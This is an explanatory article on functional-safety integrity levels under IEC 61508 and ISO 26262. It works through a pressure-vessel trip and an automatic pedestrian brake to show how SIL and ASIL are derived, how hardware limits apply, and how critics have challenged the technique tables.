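# Integrity levels and graduated response in functional safety: IEC 61508, ISO 26262 and learned components

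## Hazards, safety functions and the two kinds of failure

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly when needed. It covers a switch that must cut a boiler's burner when the pressure climbs, but not the boiler's thick steel wall, which protects people without having to act. Functional safety applies to chemical plants, machine tools, trains and cars. The two families of standards most relevant here are IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), for electrical and programmable systems in general, and ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for road vehicles. Both use integrity levels to grade how dependable a protective function has to be. Both also require designers to decide in advance how the equipment will respond when something goes wrong.

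IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 were designed for hardware that wears out and software that people write from a specification. A machine-learned component, which is fitted to data, is not quite either. How far the standards cover it depends on how they define certain terms.

### Equipment, hazard and risk

A steel vessel in a chemical plant holds flammable gas at 8 bar (the figures are illustrative). At 9.5 bar, an alarm sounds in the control room. At 10.5 bar, an automatic trip, made up of a pressure sensor, a small computer and a valve, shuts off the feed. At 12 bar, the vessel's rated limit, a spring-loaded relief valve opens and lets gas out.

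Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines the standard's terms, and Slovenia's standards institute adopted it unaltered (SIST, 2011). The vessel is the equipment under control, meaning the plant or machinery that does the useful work. The gas under pressure is a hazard, or potential source of harm, and harm includes damage to property and the environment as well as to people. A rupture would be a hazardous event. Part 4 defines the event separately from the harm because whether a rupture hurts anyone depends on who is nearby and whether they can get away. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity.

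The same dictionary defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", so a safe system can still carry some risk. Tolerable risk is the risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. This is a social judgement, and IEC 61508 gives no figure for it. Engineers estimate the risk from the equipment and its ordinary controls as if there were no protection, and compare it with the tolerable risk. Protection must then reduce the risk to a tolerable level. The risk that remains is called residual risk.

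A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, against one specific hazardous event. A safe state is a condition in which the risk from a given hazard is acceptable. "Close the feed valve when the pressure reaches 10.5 bar" is a safety function against rupture. The term refers to the action, not the device that performs it, and one computer may perform several safety functions. A demand is an occasion on which a safety function has to act, which in this example is each time the pressure rises to 10.5 bar. IEC 61508 does not cover the design of the relief valve because the valve has no electronics, but designers may still count the risk it removes.

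In a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians, the moving car is the equipment under control, the hazardous event is a collision with someone on foot, and a demand arises when a person is in the car's path and the driver does not brake. The protective function can itself create a hazard, in a way that has no close match in the vessel. Shutting the vessel's feed for no reason mostly costs money, but a car that brakes hard when the motorway ahead is clear may be hit by a lorry behind it.

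ISO 26262 deals with that second danger, since it covers harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. *Developments in ISO 26262* (Ward, 2024), a talk by the head of functional safety at the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, describes malfunction as only one of several causes of unsafe behaviour. Another is malicious action, which has its own cybersecurity standard. A third is behaviour that the designers intended but that turns out to be unsafe, which is covered by a separate standard, ISO 21448. If the camera system overlooks a pedestrian in a dark coat while every part works as designed, the case belongs largely to ISO 21448.

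### Random and systematic failure

Suppose the pressure in the vessel reaches 10.5 bar and the feed valve stays open. Two quite different histories could lie behind this.

In one, the spring that should push the valve shut has been corroding for six years, and it snaps. This is a random hardware failure, which comes from physical degradation. IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry glossary, explains that nobody can predict a single failure with certainty, but the rate may be predictable, which makes calculation possible.

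Engineers estimate the failure rate mostly by counting. If 1,000 valves of the same make run for a year, they accumulate 8.76 million valve-hours. If nine springs break, the estimated failure rate λ is 9 divided by 8.76 million, or about one failure per million hours. When the rate is constant, the chance that a given valve fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt), which is about 0.9% over the next year. Nine is a small count, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly four to seventeen, so the true rate could be half the estimate or nearly double. The estimate is still useful, and it rests on assumptions that an engineer can check: the valves are alike, they fail independently, and next year's valves will work in much the same conditions as this year's.

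In the other history, nothing has broken, but an engineer configured the pressure sensor for a range of 0 to 10 bar. The signal tops out at 10, so the computer never receives the reading of 10.5 that would make it close the valve. The alarm at 9.5 bar still works, so years of normal running do not reveal the error. This is a systematic failure, which has a definite cause in design, manufacture or procedure and can be removed only by changing that cause. Fitting a new sensor with the same settings would not help, nor would adding a second such sensor beside the first.

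Counting failures does not show how likely this kind is. A vessel will fail in this way at every demand on the trip if the setting is wrong, and never if it is right, so a thousand identical vessels amount to a single trial. An engineer would need to know how likely it is that an undiscovered mistake remains in the design, and how often the plant will produce the conditions that expose it. Past mistakes are poor evidence about this, because people correct them once they find them.

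IEC 61508 classes all software failures as systematic, since a program does not wear out. But a deterministic program can still fail at unpredictable times because its inputs are unpredictable, and under a fixed pattern of use, testing can in principle bound how often it fails. If a program fails a fraction p of demands, the chance that it handles n independent demands without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure probability of p or worse with 95% confidence, a tester therefore needs about 3/p demands in a row with no failure.

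Demonstrating a rate of one failure in 100 demands takes about 300 demands without a failure, which a test rig can supply. A rate of one in 100,000, the lowest that IEC 61508 lets designers target for a single electronic system that acts only rarely, takes about 300,000. For systems in frequent or continuous use, the lowest target is one dangerous failure per billion hours, which would take three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, to demonstrate. The test demands also have to resemble those the plant will produce, and a change to the program puts earlier results in doubt. The probability of systematic failures therefore seems difficult, but not always impossible, to quantify, which is consistent with the IEC's wording that it "cannot in general be quantified".

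The standard handles this with a compromise. It sets numerical targets for safety functions, along with requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults, which by its own account rest on experience and judgement from industry. Designers who meet all the requirements may then claim that the function achieves its numerical target. The resulting figure is partly a calculation from failure rates and partly a judgement that a careful process has kept mistakes rare enough, and it does not show how much each contributes. ISO 26262 relies on the same division, and Ward identifies the root causes of malfunctions as random hardware faults or systematic defects.

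Human error does not fit well into the division between random and systematic failures. When a tired operator misses an alarm, no component has worn out, and the lapse is not a design error. The IADC Lexicon counts such lapses as random failures because they also occur at a rate, but IEC 61508 limits random failures to hardware. The vocabulary in IEC (2025), a draft of the standard's third edition, adds a definition of human error.

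### Why a response can come in stages

A response can be graduated because the available actions differ in how much they disrupt operation and how much risk they remove. An alarm takes a minute of the operator's attention, but it removes risk only if the operator understands it and does the right thing. Restricting the process, for example by halving the feed, reduces output and gives more time to respond. Shutdown removes the source of the extra pressure but may lose a day's production. Mitigation, such as water sprays and a blast wall, only limits the harm if the vessel bursts. If shutdown were the only response, designers would have to either trigger it early and accept many needless shutdowns, or trigger it late and leave no margin. With several responses, the less disruptive ones can come early, when most disturbances are still harmless, and the more disruptive ones can wait until the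 evidence of danger is strong.

Staging also reduces the number of demands on each later layer. Suppose the pressure rises to the alarm point twice a year, and the operator brings it back down nine times in ten. The trip then faces a demand about once in five years. If the trip fails once in a hundred demands, the relief valve has to lift about once in 500 years. If the valve also fails once in a hundred demands, the pressure exceeds the vessel's rated limit, with no further protection, about once in 50,000 years. The failure probabilities multiply, so the overall rate is low even though no single layer is especially reliable.

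The multiplication is valid only if the stages fail independently. *System Reliability Theory*, a set of lecture slides by the Norwegian reliability engineer Rausand, lists independence among the properties of a proper protection layer, meaning that no common cause can disable it along with any other layer that the designers claim. The layer must also address one specific hazardous event, be designed to deal with both random and systematic failures, and allow regular testing. Many real arrangements would struggle to meet the independence condition. If the alarm and the trip read the same sensor, and the sensor sticks at 8 bar, both fail at once, leaving only the relief valve.

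The car's stages are a warning chime, a limit on engine power, full braking, and a bonnet that springs up to soften the impact. They have to fit into a second or two, which leaves a human little time to act between them. The harm from acting wrongly also rises more steeply than in the plant. A needless chime is annoying, but needless full braking can injure someone, so braking should require more confidence that a pedestrian is there than the chime does.

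### The standards and their editions

The IEC published the first edition of the IEC 61508 vocabulary on 3 December 1998 (IEC, 1998) and withdrew it on 30 April 2010, the day it issued the second edition of Part 1 (IEC, 2010). The standard is deliberately generic. Its two stated objectives are to help committees in particular industries write their own standards and to serve where no such standard exists.

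IEC 61511 is the process industry's version of IEC 61508 and would govern the trip on the pressure vessel. *EN 61508-4:2001* (2001), from CENELEC, the European electrotechnical standards body, lists it as a sector implementation, alongside standards for machinery and nuclear plants. The main part of IEC 61511 is still the 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment, although IEC (2026) sells the whole set under a 2026 date.

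Cars got their own standard, ISO 26262, in 2011. The 2018 second edition extended it from passenger cars to trucks, buses and motorcycles and added a part on semiconductors, according to *Understanding ISO 26262*, a blog post by the company Leadvent Group.

Both standards are under revision, and IEC 61508 is much further along, though its revision has been slow. A committee draft went out for comment in the autumn of 2022. Ladkin (2022), in *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, announced it to a mailing list of safety engineers and warned that parts of it would make some people "very unhappy". National committees received a draft for voting in February 2025. The final text of Part 3, on software, reached the formal approval stage on 1 June 2026, according to IEC. IEC (2026) lists Part 1 and Part 5 (methods for setting integrity levels) as still in development, with the final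 vote on both closing on 13 November 2026.

The IEC has not yet published the third edition, so the 2010 text remains in force. The sometimes quoted date of September 2026 seems to come from a catalogue entry for the voting draft, IEC (2025), which lists a publication date of 7 September 2026 beside the status "Not Published". That planned date was missed. The 61508 Association, a UK industry group whose members work on the text, forecasts early 2027 on its *Standards Development* page. The page is out of date on the drafts, but the forecast fits a vote that closed in November. The new Part 1 is already designated IEC 61508-1:2026, so publication in the last weeks of 2026 is also possible. The new edition's changes include clearer wording on artificial intelligence and human factors, more detailed requirements on people's competence, and new rules on how independent the people who check a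 safety system must be.

The third edition of ISO 26262 is further from publication. At the end of July 2026, ISO still listed Part 1 at stage 20.60, which means that comments on a working draft have closed. Part 1 had reached that stage on 3 March. A committee draft, a public enquiry and a final vote would normally follow. In January 2024, Ward estimated that the edition would be published in the last quarter of 2027, subject to change. That date now looks hard to meet, given that IEC 61508 took four years to get from its committee draft to its final vote.

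## Safety integrity levels in IEC 61508

Under IEC 61508, designers specify both what a safety function must do and how often it may fail to do it. For the vessel's trip, "Close the feed valve when the pressure reaches 10.5 bar" specifies only the action. Rausand calls the required action a function requirement and the required probability of success an integrity requirement. The standard grades integrity requirements by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest.

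### A level belongs to a function

A SIL applies to the whole chain of equipment that carries out a safety function, which for the trip means the sensor, the computer and the feed valve. Manufacturers nevertheless advertise single parts as "SIL 3" sensors or valves. *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, an IEC answer from 2005 reprinted by the automation company Omron, explains that such a label means only that the part can support functions up to SIL 3. The label limits what a designer may claim for any function that uses the part, but it doesn't guarantee that the function reaches SIL 3.

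A safety function can be poor even if its parts have high SIL ratings. The chain fails if any part fails, so the parts' failure probabilities add up. Omron's *Suppliers are quoting that their products conform to IEC 61508* gives the example of a part that is installed incorrectly. The designers may also have specified the wrong action, such as a very reliable trip that closes the valve at 13 bar when the vessel is rated for 12.

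The confusion is common enough that the draft third edition includes wording meant to remove it. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the voting draft of Part 1, says that designers can apply the standard to part of a safety function but that the standard gives no final SIL statement for that part.

### The bands and the two measures

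Each level corresponds to a range of target failure figures, which IEC 61508 expresses in two ways. PFDavg is the average probability that a safety function fails when a demand occurs. PFH is the average frequency per hour of dangerous failures, which are those that stop the function from acting when it is needed.

| Level | PFDavg (rare demands) | Risk reduction factor | PFH (frequent or continuous demands) |
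|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

For both failure measures, a band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper limit. The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by PFDavg. If the sensor, the computer and the valve each fail on 0.0004 of demands, all three are in the SIL 3 range, but the chain fails on about 0.0012 of demands, which is in the SIL 2 range.

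PFDavg applies when demands come no more than once a year. In the 1998 edition, demands also had to come no more than twice as often as the tests for hidden faults, according to *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems* (Brown, 2000), a paper from Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The 2010 edition kept only the once-a-year limit.

IEC 61508 has two measures because a hidden fault does no harm until a demand arrives. If demands are rare, a technician will probably find the fault first, and the designer can take credit for the testing. If the function has to act every day, the next demand will almost certainly come before the next test, so nearly every dangerous failure leads to a hazardous event and only the failure rate matters. In the extreme case there are no separate demands, as in Brown's example of a control loop that must hold a temperature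 below some limit at all times. He notes that such functions are rare in process plants.

Each PFH band is the matching PFDavg band divided by 10,000 hours, a little more than a year. The two columns therefore roughly agree for a function with about one demand a year, but not for others.

### Deriving a level for the pressure trip

IEC 61508 does not say which level any particular function needs. Process engineers often work it out by layer of protection analysis. They multiply the frequency of an event that could lead to harm by the failure probability of each independent layer already in place, and compare the result with the frequency they can tolerate. The new function has to close the gap. In Brown's notation, if F_np is the frequency of the hazardous event without the function and F_t is the tolerable frequency, then the function needs

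PFDavg = F_t / F_np.

Suppose the vessel's ordinary pressure control fails 0.1 times a year. The relief valve fails to open 1 time in 100, and the response to the alarm fails 1 time in 10. The company has decided to tolerate at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ ruptures a year, or one in two million years.

| | Alarm has its own sensor | Alarm shares the trip's sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Control failures per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
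| Relief valve fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Alarm response fails | 0.1 | no credit |
| Ruptures per year without the trip | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| Tolerable ruptures per year | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| PFDavg the trip needs | 0.005 (SIL 2) | 0.0005 (SIL 3) |

In the second column, the alarm is not independent of the trip, so the analyst gives the alarm no credit and the trip has to provide ten times as much risk reduction. Giving the alarm its own sensor will usually be cheaper than building a SIL 3 trip.

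The standards restrict some of the inputs. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional Safety* (2009), which reproduces the 2003 edition of IEC 61511-1 for the process industry, forbids analysts from assuming a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for an ordinary control system. That is about 0.09 per year, so the figure of 0.1 is just above this minimum. IEC 61508 has the same limit, and Brown explains that it prevents designers from overstating the control system's reliability to relax the requirement on the trip.

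If the alarm runs on the ordinary control system, the standard also limits the claimed risk reduction to below 10, so the alarm's 1 in 10 is already at that limit. Even 1 in 10 would be too optimistic if the alarm ran on the same computer whose failure started the event. The analyst must also look for shared causes outside the electronics. One question in the Bureau of Indian Standards' text is whether the material that plugs a relief valve could also plug the sensors. If the vessel held something sticky, the relief valve's 1 in 100 might not be independent of the trip either.

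The required level is sensitive to the inputs. If the relief valve fails 1 time in 15 instead of 1 in 100, the first column also comes out at SIL 3. A company that chose a tolerable frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per year would also need SIL 3 for the same vessel. The level is also less precise than the calculation behind it. A trip with a PFDavg of 0.0099 is a SIL 2 trip, but it would allow a rupture about once in a million years, twice the tolerable frequency. The specification should therefore state the required PFDavg of 0.005 as well as the level.

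Some companies skip most of the analysis used to set integrity levels when the equipment is familiar. Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's *Application of IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 in the Norwegian Petroleum Industry* (2020) lists minimum levels for standard functions such as emergency shutdown. It bases these levels on what typical equipment can achieve, calculated from industry reliability data. This approach is quick and consistent, and it stops a new installation from being worse than established ones. But the levels aren't derived from the facility's hazards, so the guideline still calls for a quantitative risk assessment of the whole facility.

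Brown also considers functions that make an event less harmful but not less frequent, such as a water deluge. IEC 61508 gives no explicit method for these. Brown suggests comparing the tolerable frequency of the event with and without mitigation. If the company could tolerate 10⁻⁵ ruptures a year with a working deluge but only 5 × 10⁻⁷ without one, the deluge has to provide a risk reduction factor of 20, which is SIL 1.

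The Bureau of Indian Standards' text describes SIL 4 functions as rare in the process industry and tells designers to avoid them where reasonably practicable, because that performance is hard to maintain over the life of a plant. If an analysis arrives at SIL 4, the text suggests reconsidering the process to make it inherently safer, or adding layers of protection. A SIL 4 function is acceptable only if analysis and testing explicitly demonstrate that it meets its target, or if there is both extensive operating experience and enough hardware failure data.

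### Checking a single channel

The trip needs a PFDavg of 0.005, and the designers have given it a single channel with one sensor, one computer and one valve. Suppose the sensor and the computer detect and report nearly all of their own faults. The main undetected fault is then a broken valve spring, which occurs about once per million hours. The break goes unnoticed because the valve stays open in normal operation whether or not the spring works. A technician finds it only in a proof test, by commanding the valve to close.

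Let λ be the rate of dangerous failures that go undetected, and T the time between proof tests. At a time t after the last test, the probability that the channel has already failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. It rises in a straight line from zero just after a test to λT just before the next one. A demand may come at any point in between, so the average is

PFDavg = λT/2.

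With λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a test once a year (every 8,760 hours), the result is 0.0044. The trip meets its target of 0.005 with about 12% to spare.

That margin is smaller than the uncertainty in λ. The estimate of one failure per million hours came from nine broken springs, and there could easily have been seventeen. With seventeen, PFDavg would be 0.0085, which is still SIL 2 but misses the target. A cautious designer would test every six months, which would bring PFDavg down to about 0.0043, or collect more data.

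The formula also assumes that every test finds every fault. Suppose technicians move the valve only part of the way, to avoid interrupting production, and this reveals 80% of the faults. The other 20% stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years. The faults that the annual test can find contribute 0.0035 to the trip's failure probability, and the other 20% contribute 0.0088. The total is 0.012, which lowers the trip to SIL 1.

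If the alarm shared the trip's sensor, the target would be 0.0005. A single channel could meet it only if it were tested every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks. Designers would normally add a second channel instead, and would then have to allow for causes that disable both.

The same channel gets a lower rating if demands are frequent. If the trip had to act every week, PFH would be the relevant measure, and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour falls just inside SIL 1. The yearly test would no longer count towards the rating.

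### How the hardware caps the claim

Even if the PFDavg is low enough for SIL 2, Part 2 of IEC 61508 limits the SIL that the designers can claim, based on how the hardware is arranged and how it tends to fail. The limit is there because failure data can be optimistic and complicated devices may fail in ways that nobody has listed.

Hardware fault tolerance is the number of faults the hardware can have and still perform the safety function. The single-channel trip has a tolerance of 0, since one broken spring disables it. Two valves in series on the feed, either of which can stop the flow, have a tolerance of 1.

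The safe failure fraction is the share of failures that are either safe or detected. Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology* quotes the IEC definition of a safe failure, which covers failures that set off the safety function needlessly. If λ_S is the rate of safe failures, λ_DD the rate of dangerous failures that diagnostics detect, and λ_DU the rate of dangerous failures that they miss, then

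safe failure fraction = (λ_S + λ_DD) / (λ_S + λ_DD + λ_DU).

Compressed air holds the vessel's feed valve open against its spring. A leak in the air line lets the spring close the valve, which stops production but is safe. If the air line leaks twice per million hours and the spring breaks once, the safe failure fraction is 2/3, or 67%.

Part 2 then sets the highest safety integrity level that each element can support. The limits are less strict for simple elements, whose failure modes are fully known and backed by dependable data, than for complex ones such as microprocessors.

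| Safe failure fraction | Simple, tolerance 0 | Simple, tolerance 1 | Complex, tolerance 0 | Complex, tolerance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | not allowed | SIL 1 |
| 60% to 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

Because the valve is a simple device, a safe failure fraction of 67% is enough for it to support SIL 2 on its own. The computer is complex and needs at least 90%. In a single channel, the element with the lowest SIL limit determines the maximum SIL for the whole function.

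Making a valve more reliable can lower the SIL that can be claimed for it, because fewer safe failures mean a lower safe failure fraction. Suppose the manufacturer improves the air line and leaks fall from two per million hours to one. The springs break as often as before, so PFDavg is still 0.0044, but the safe failure fraction drops to 50% and the cap drops to SIL 1. The 2010 edition added an alternative route that uses field reliability data instead of the fraction and requires a minimum fault tolerance for each level.

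Fault tolerance also affects whether a plant may keep running after a fault is detected. Under the rules that the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, a plant with a fault tolerance of 1 may keep running while technicians repair the faulty part, provided they finish within the repair time assumed in the calculation. A plant that relies on a single channel for a rarely demanded function may keep running during the repair only if other measures reduce the risk by at least as much as that function did before the fault. Otherwise the plant must shut down or follow whatever other action is specified for reaching or keeping a safe state.

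### Systematic capability and the technique tables

This arithmetic would not reveal that an engineer had set the pressure sensor to the wrong range. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) introduced systematic capability to deal with such mistakes. Systematic capability is a grade of confidence that an element's development has kept systematic failures out, and it runs from 1 to 4 to match the SILs. A manufacturer can earn a grade by following the standard's design and development requirements, or by showing from records of use that the element has worked well enough in similar conditions.

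The SIL that the designers may claim for the trip is therefore the lowest of those allowed by its PFDavg, the hardware cap and the systematic capability of its elements. If a single-channel trip reaches SIL 2 on the calculation and on the hardware table, but its sensor's built-in software has a systematic capability of only 1, the designers can claim no more than SIL 1. The 2025 draft sharpens the distinction between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that an element has achieved.

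Only the last of these checks applies to software, because software has no random failures. Software also has no SIL on its own. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, another reprint of an IEC answer, explains "SIL 3 software" as shorthand for software whose developers used techniques suited to a specific function at SIL 3.

Part 3 of the standard lists the techniques in tables. For each level, a technique is "highly recommended", "recommended" or "not recommended", or has no recommendation either way. These rows come from the tables on testing and software architecture in the 2010 edition.

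| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run every statement in the program | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Tests take every branch | recommended | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| Tests show that each condition in a decision can change its outcome | recommended | recommended | recommended | highly recommended |
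| Software reconfigures itself while running | no recommendation | not recommended | not recommended | not recommended |
| Artificial intelligence corrects faults | no recommendation | not recommended | not recommended | not recommended |

The last row applies only to the use of artificial intelligence to work out a response to faults while the system runs, not to learned components in general.

A developer may depart from the tables. Omron's *Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures From Those Recommended*, which covers the corresponding hardware tables, says techniques are optional, but anyone who omits a highly recommended one must record the reason. The tables are therefore defaults that an assessor can question.

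Two developers can also apply the same technique with very different rigour. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, a guide for assessors, reproduces an informal scale of rigour from the standard. R1, the lowest level, has few or no objective acceptance criteria, as with testing based on judgement. R2 requires objective criteria, such as a measured share of the code run by the tests. R3 requires systematic reasoning that the software has the desired property, for example a formal proof. The standard suggests R1 for SIL 1 and SIL 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest available rigour for SIL 4.

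Assessors must also be more independent at higher levels. At SIL 1, an assessor who had no part in the work is enough. At SIL 4, the standard highly recommends a separate organisation and advises against anything less. At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the required independence depends on the project.

### Whether a stricter process lowers the failure rate

The SIL bands are a factor of ten apart, so claiming SIL 3 for a function that depends on software implies that SIL 3 techniques leave about a tenth as many dangerous failures as SIL 2 techniques do. Critics have challenged this assumption behind the technique tables for more than twenty years. It is not obvious why testing every branch, along with the other techniques added at SIL 3, should reduce dangerous failures that much.

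*Software SILs*, an article in the newsletter of Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club, says that there is "no technical basis" for linking the recommended techniques to a software failure rate. It argues that a link could at best hold on average, which would not show that a given project has achieved the rate. It complains that, in practice, developers treat compliance with the tables as enough to claim the failure rate. It also objects that two trips with deliberately different software get no credit for the difference, because both programs must still meet the requirements for the top-level SIL.

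McDermid, in *Software Safety*, asks whether there is any evidence that risk varies with the level at all, which is a weaker claim than the factor of ten. He proposes relying more on evidence about the finished product. Different standards derive SILs in different ways, and Redmill, in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, argues that none explains the concept satisfactorily, so people apply it inconsistently and sometimes wrongly. Thomas (2003) goes furthest, arguing in the conference talk *Issues in Safety Assurance* that SILs are harmful to safety and that engineers should abandon them.

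There is some evidence that careful development reduces mistakes. Ladkin (2005) reports a discussion in which he, McDermid, Thomas and Peter Amey agreed that good practice at the time left less than one defect per thousand lines of delivered code. Two of the critics of SILs therefore accepted that process affects the number of defects. It is difficult, however, to infer a failure rate from that number. At just under one defect per thousand lines, a program of 10,000 lines might contain nine. If each causes a failure once in a million demands, the program is excellent. But even a program with a single defect could fail at every demand, as the trip does when its sensor is set to the wrong range.

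Comparing the records of SIL 2 and SIL 3 software would not easily show whether the techniques used at the higher level reduce failures. Teams that work at that level may be more experienced, and they have a reason to keep their programs small, so either factor might explain a lower failure rate. Dangerous failures at these levels should also be so rare that a single company would see few of them. Large fleets would provide more evidence. Railway signalling has thousands of units in service that their makers claim meet SIL 4. About 34,000 unit-years without a dangerous failure would support a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour with 95% confidence, if past use resembles future use.

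In its defence of SILs, reprinted by Omron, the IEC accepts that measures against systematic failures generally need a qualitative assessment, but it calls the bands a valuable framework for comparing different levels of achievement. Brown's related reason for having levels is that they let the standard match the strictness of its techniques to the risk reduction required. On this view, a SIL is mainly a way of deciding how much care a function deserves. Because a project has limited time, it makes sense to spend more of it on the software that keeps a vessel from bursting than on the software that records production figures.

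Another reply is that some of the listed techniques do produce direct evidence about the software. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (2025), a mailing-list exchange among safety engineers, Derek Jones describes the idea that following a process leads to reliable code as a belief. A respondent answers that developers now have many ways to rigorously establish objective properties of code. He cites Tokeneer, an access-control system of about 10,000 lines built with the US National Security Agency to try to avoid all bugs. He recalls that only two bugs came to light later.

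This reply is strongest at SIL 4, where the standard requires the highest rigour, and weakest at SIL 1 and SIL 2, where judgement may be enough. Even at SIL 4, it covers only whether the program meets its specification. A proof that the trip closes the valve at a reading of 10.5 would be valid even if the sensor could not read above 10. Thomas lists inadequate specifications first among the reasons systems fail, and the engineer Nancy Leveson has long argued that software contributes to accidents mostly through flawed requirements.

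The defence of SILs as a way to allocate care seems reasonable, and the critics have not shown that abandoning the levels would make systems safer. But that defence does not justify how layer of protection analysis uses the levels. The analysis multiplies the trip's PFDavg by the failure probabilities of the other layers and compares the product with 5 × 10⁻⁷ ruptures a year. That calculation needs the probability that the trip fails for any reason, including a mistake in its software or settings, but the 0.0044 covers only broken hardware. If there were a 1% chance that an undiscovered mistake disabled the trip completely, its overall failure probability would be about 0.014, and the expected frequency of ruptures would be nearly three times what the company decided to tolerate.

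## Automotive integrity levels in ISO 26262

The calculation behind the pressure trip's level is hard to apply to a car, because a car encounters thousands of different situations and the driver can often recover from a fault. ISO 26262 therefore rates how dangerous a malfunction would be, without considering how often it occurs. The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. A rating of QM, below A, means ordinary quality management is enough.

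Engineers list the ways a system such as the brakes could malfunction and combine each malfunction with driving situations. Each combination is a hazardous event. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) considered 201 situations for conventional hydraulic brakes alone in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, a report for the US road safety regulator. A safety goal, a top-level requirement such as "prevent unintended braking", then takes the highest ASIL among its hazardous events.

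### Severity, exposure and controllability

Each hazardous event receives three ratings.

| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
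| 4 | (no such class) | High probability | (no such class) |

Severity is the extent of the injuries if the accident happens. One method in the standard uses the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (virtually unsurvivable). An event is rated S3 if the chance of an injury of grade 5 or 6 exceeds 10%. It is rated S2 if it does not meet the S3 threshold but the chance of an injury of grade 3 or above exceeds 10%.

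Exposure is how often the car is in the situation, not how often the part fails. As a guide, E2 covers situations that take up less than 1% of driving time, E3 those between 1% and 10%, and E4 those above 10%. For brief situations, engineers can count occurrences instead. A few times a year is E2, once a month or more is E3, and almost every drive is E4.

Controllability is the chance that the people involved will avoid the harm by reacting in time. At C1, at least 99% of average drivers or other road users avoid the harm. At C2, between 90% and 99% do, and at C3, fewer than 90%.

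The ratings then give the ASIL:

| Severity | Controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | C1 | QM | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | C2 | QM | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | C3 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2 | C1 | QM | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | C2 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2 | C3 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3 | C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S3 | C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3 | C3 | A | B | C | D |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut for finding the ASIL by adding the class numbers for severity, exposure and controllability. A sum of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A. A lower sum, or a zero in any rating, means no ASIL. Only one of the 36 nonzero combinations produces ASIL D.

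The class numbers can be added because each step in exposure or controllability changes the chance of harm by roughly a factor of ten, so adding them resembles multiplying probabilities. Severity has no such scale. In the table, the step from S2 to S3 counts the same as a tenfold change in exposure, which is a value judgement.

The ratings also depend on who makes them. A team that divides "motorway driving" into narrower situations, such as "motorway driving in rain with a lorry close behind", will find a lower exposure for each one, and the standard warns against lowering the ASIL in this way. In *A Simulation-Based Methodology for Aiding Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Hazard Analysis*, Sini and Violante (2020) observe that the usual brainstorming relies heavily on the engineers' experience and is hard to repeat. SAE's guidance, *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification*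 (2018), gives worked results, but only for collisions caused by motion control systems in passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes.

### Two ratings for an automatic brake

The car from the first section brakes for pedestrians if the driver does not. One hazardous event is the automatic brake failing when someone steps into the road in town. Another is the car braking fully on a clear motorway with a lorry behind. The ratings below are illustrative.

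| | No braking for a pedestrian | Full braking on a clear motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | E3 (someone steps out close ahead about once a month) | E4 (motorway traffic is routine) |
| Controllability | C2 (most drivers brake themselves) | C3 (the lorry driver has too little time) |
| Sum | 8 | 10 |
| ASIL | B | D |

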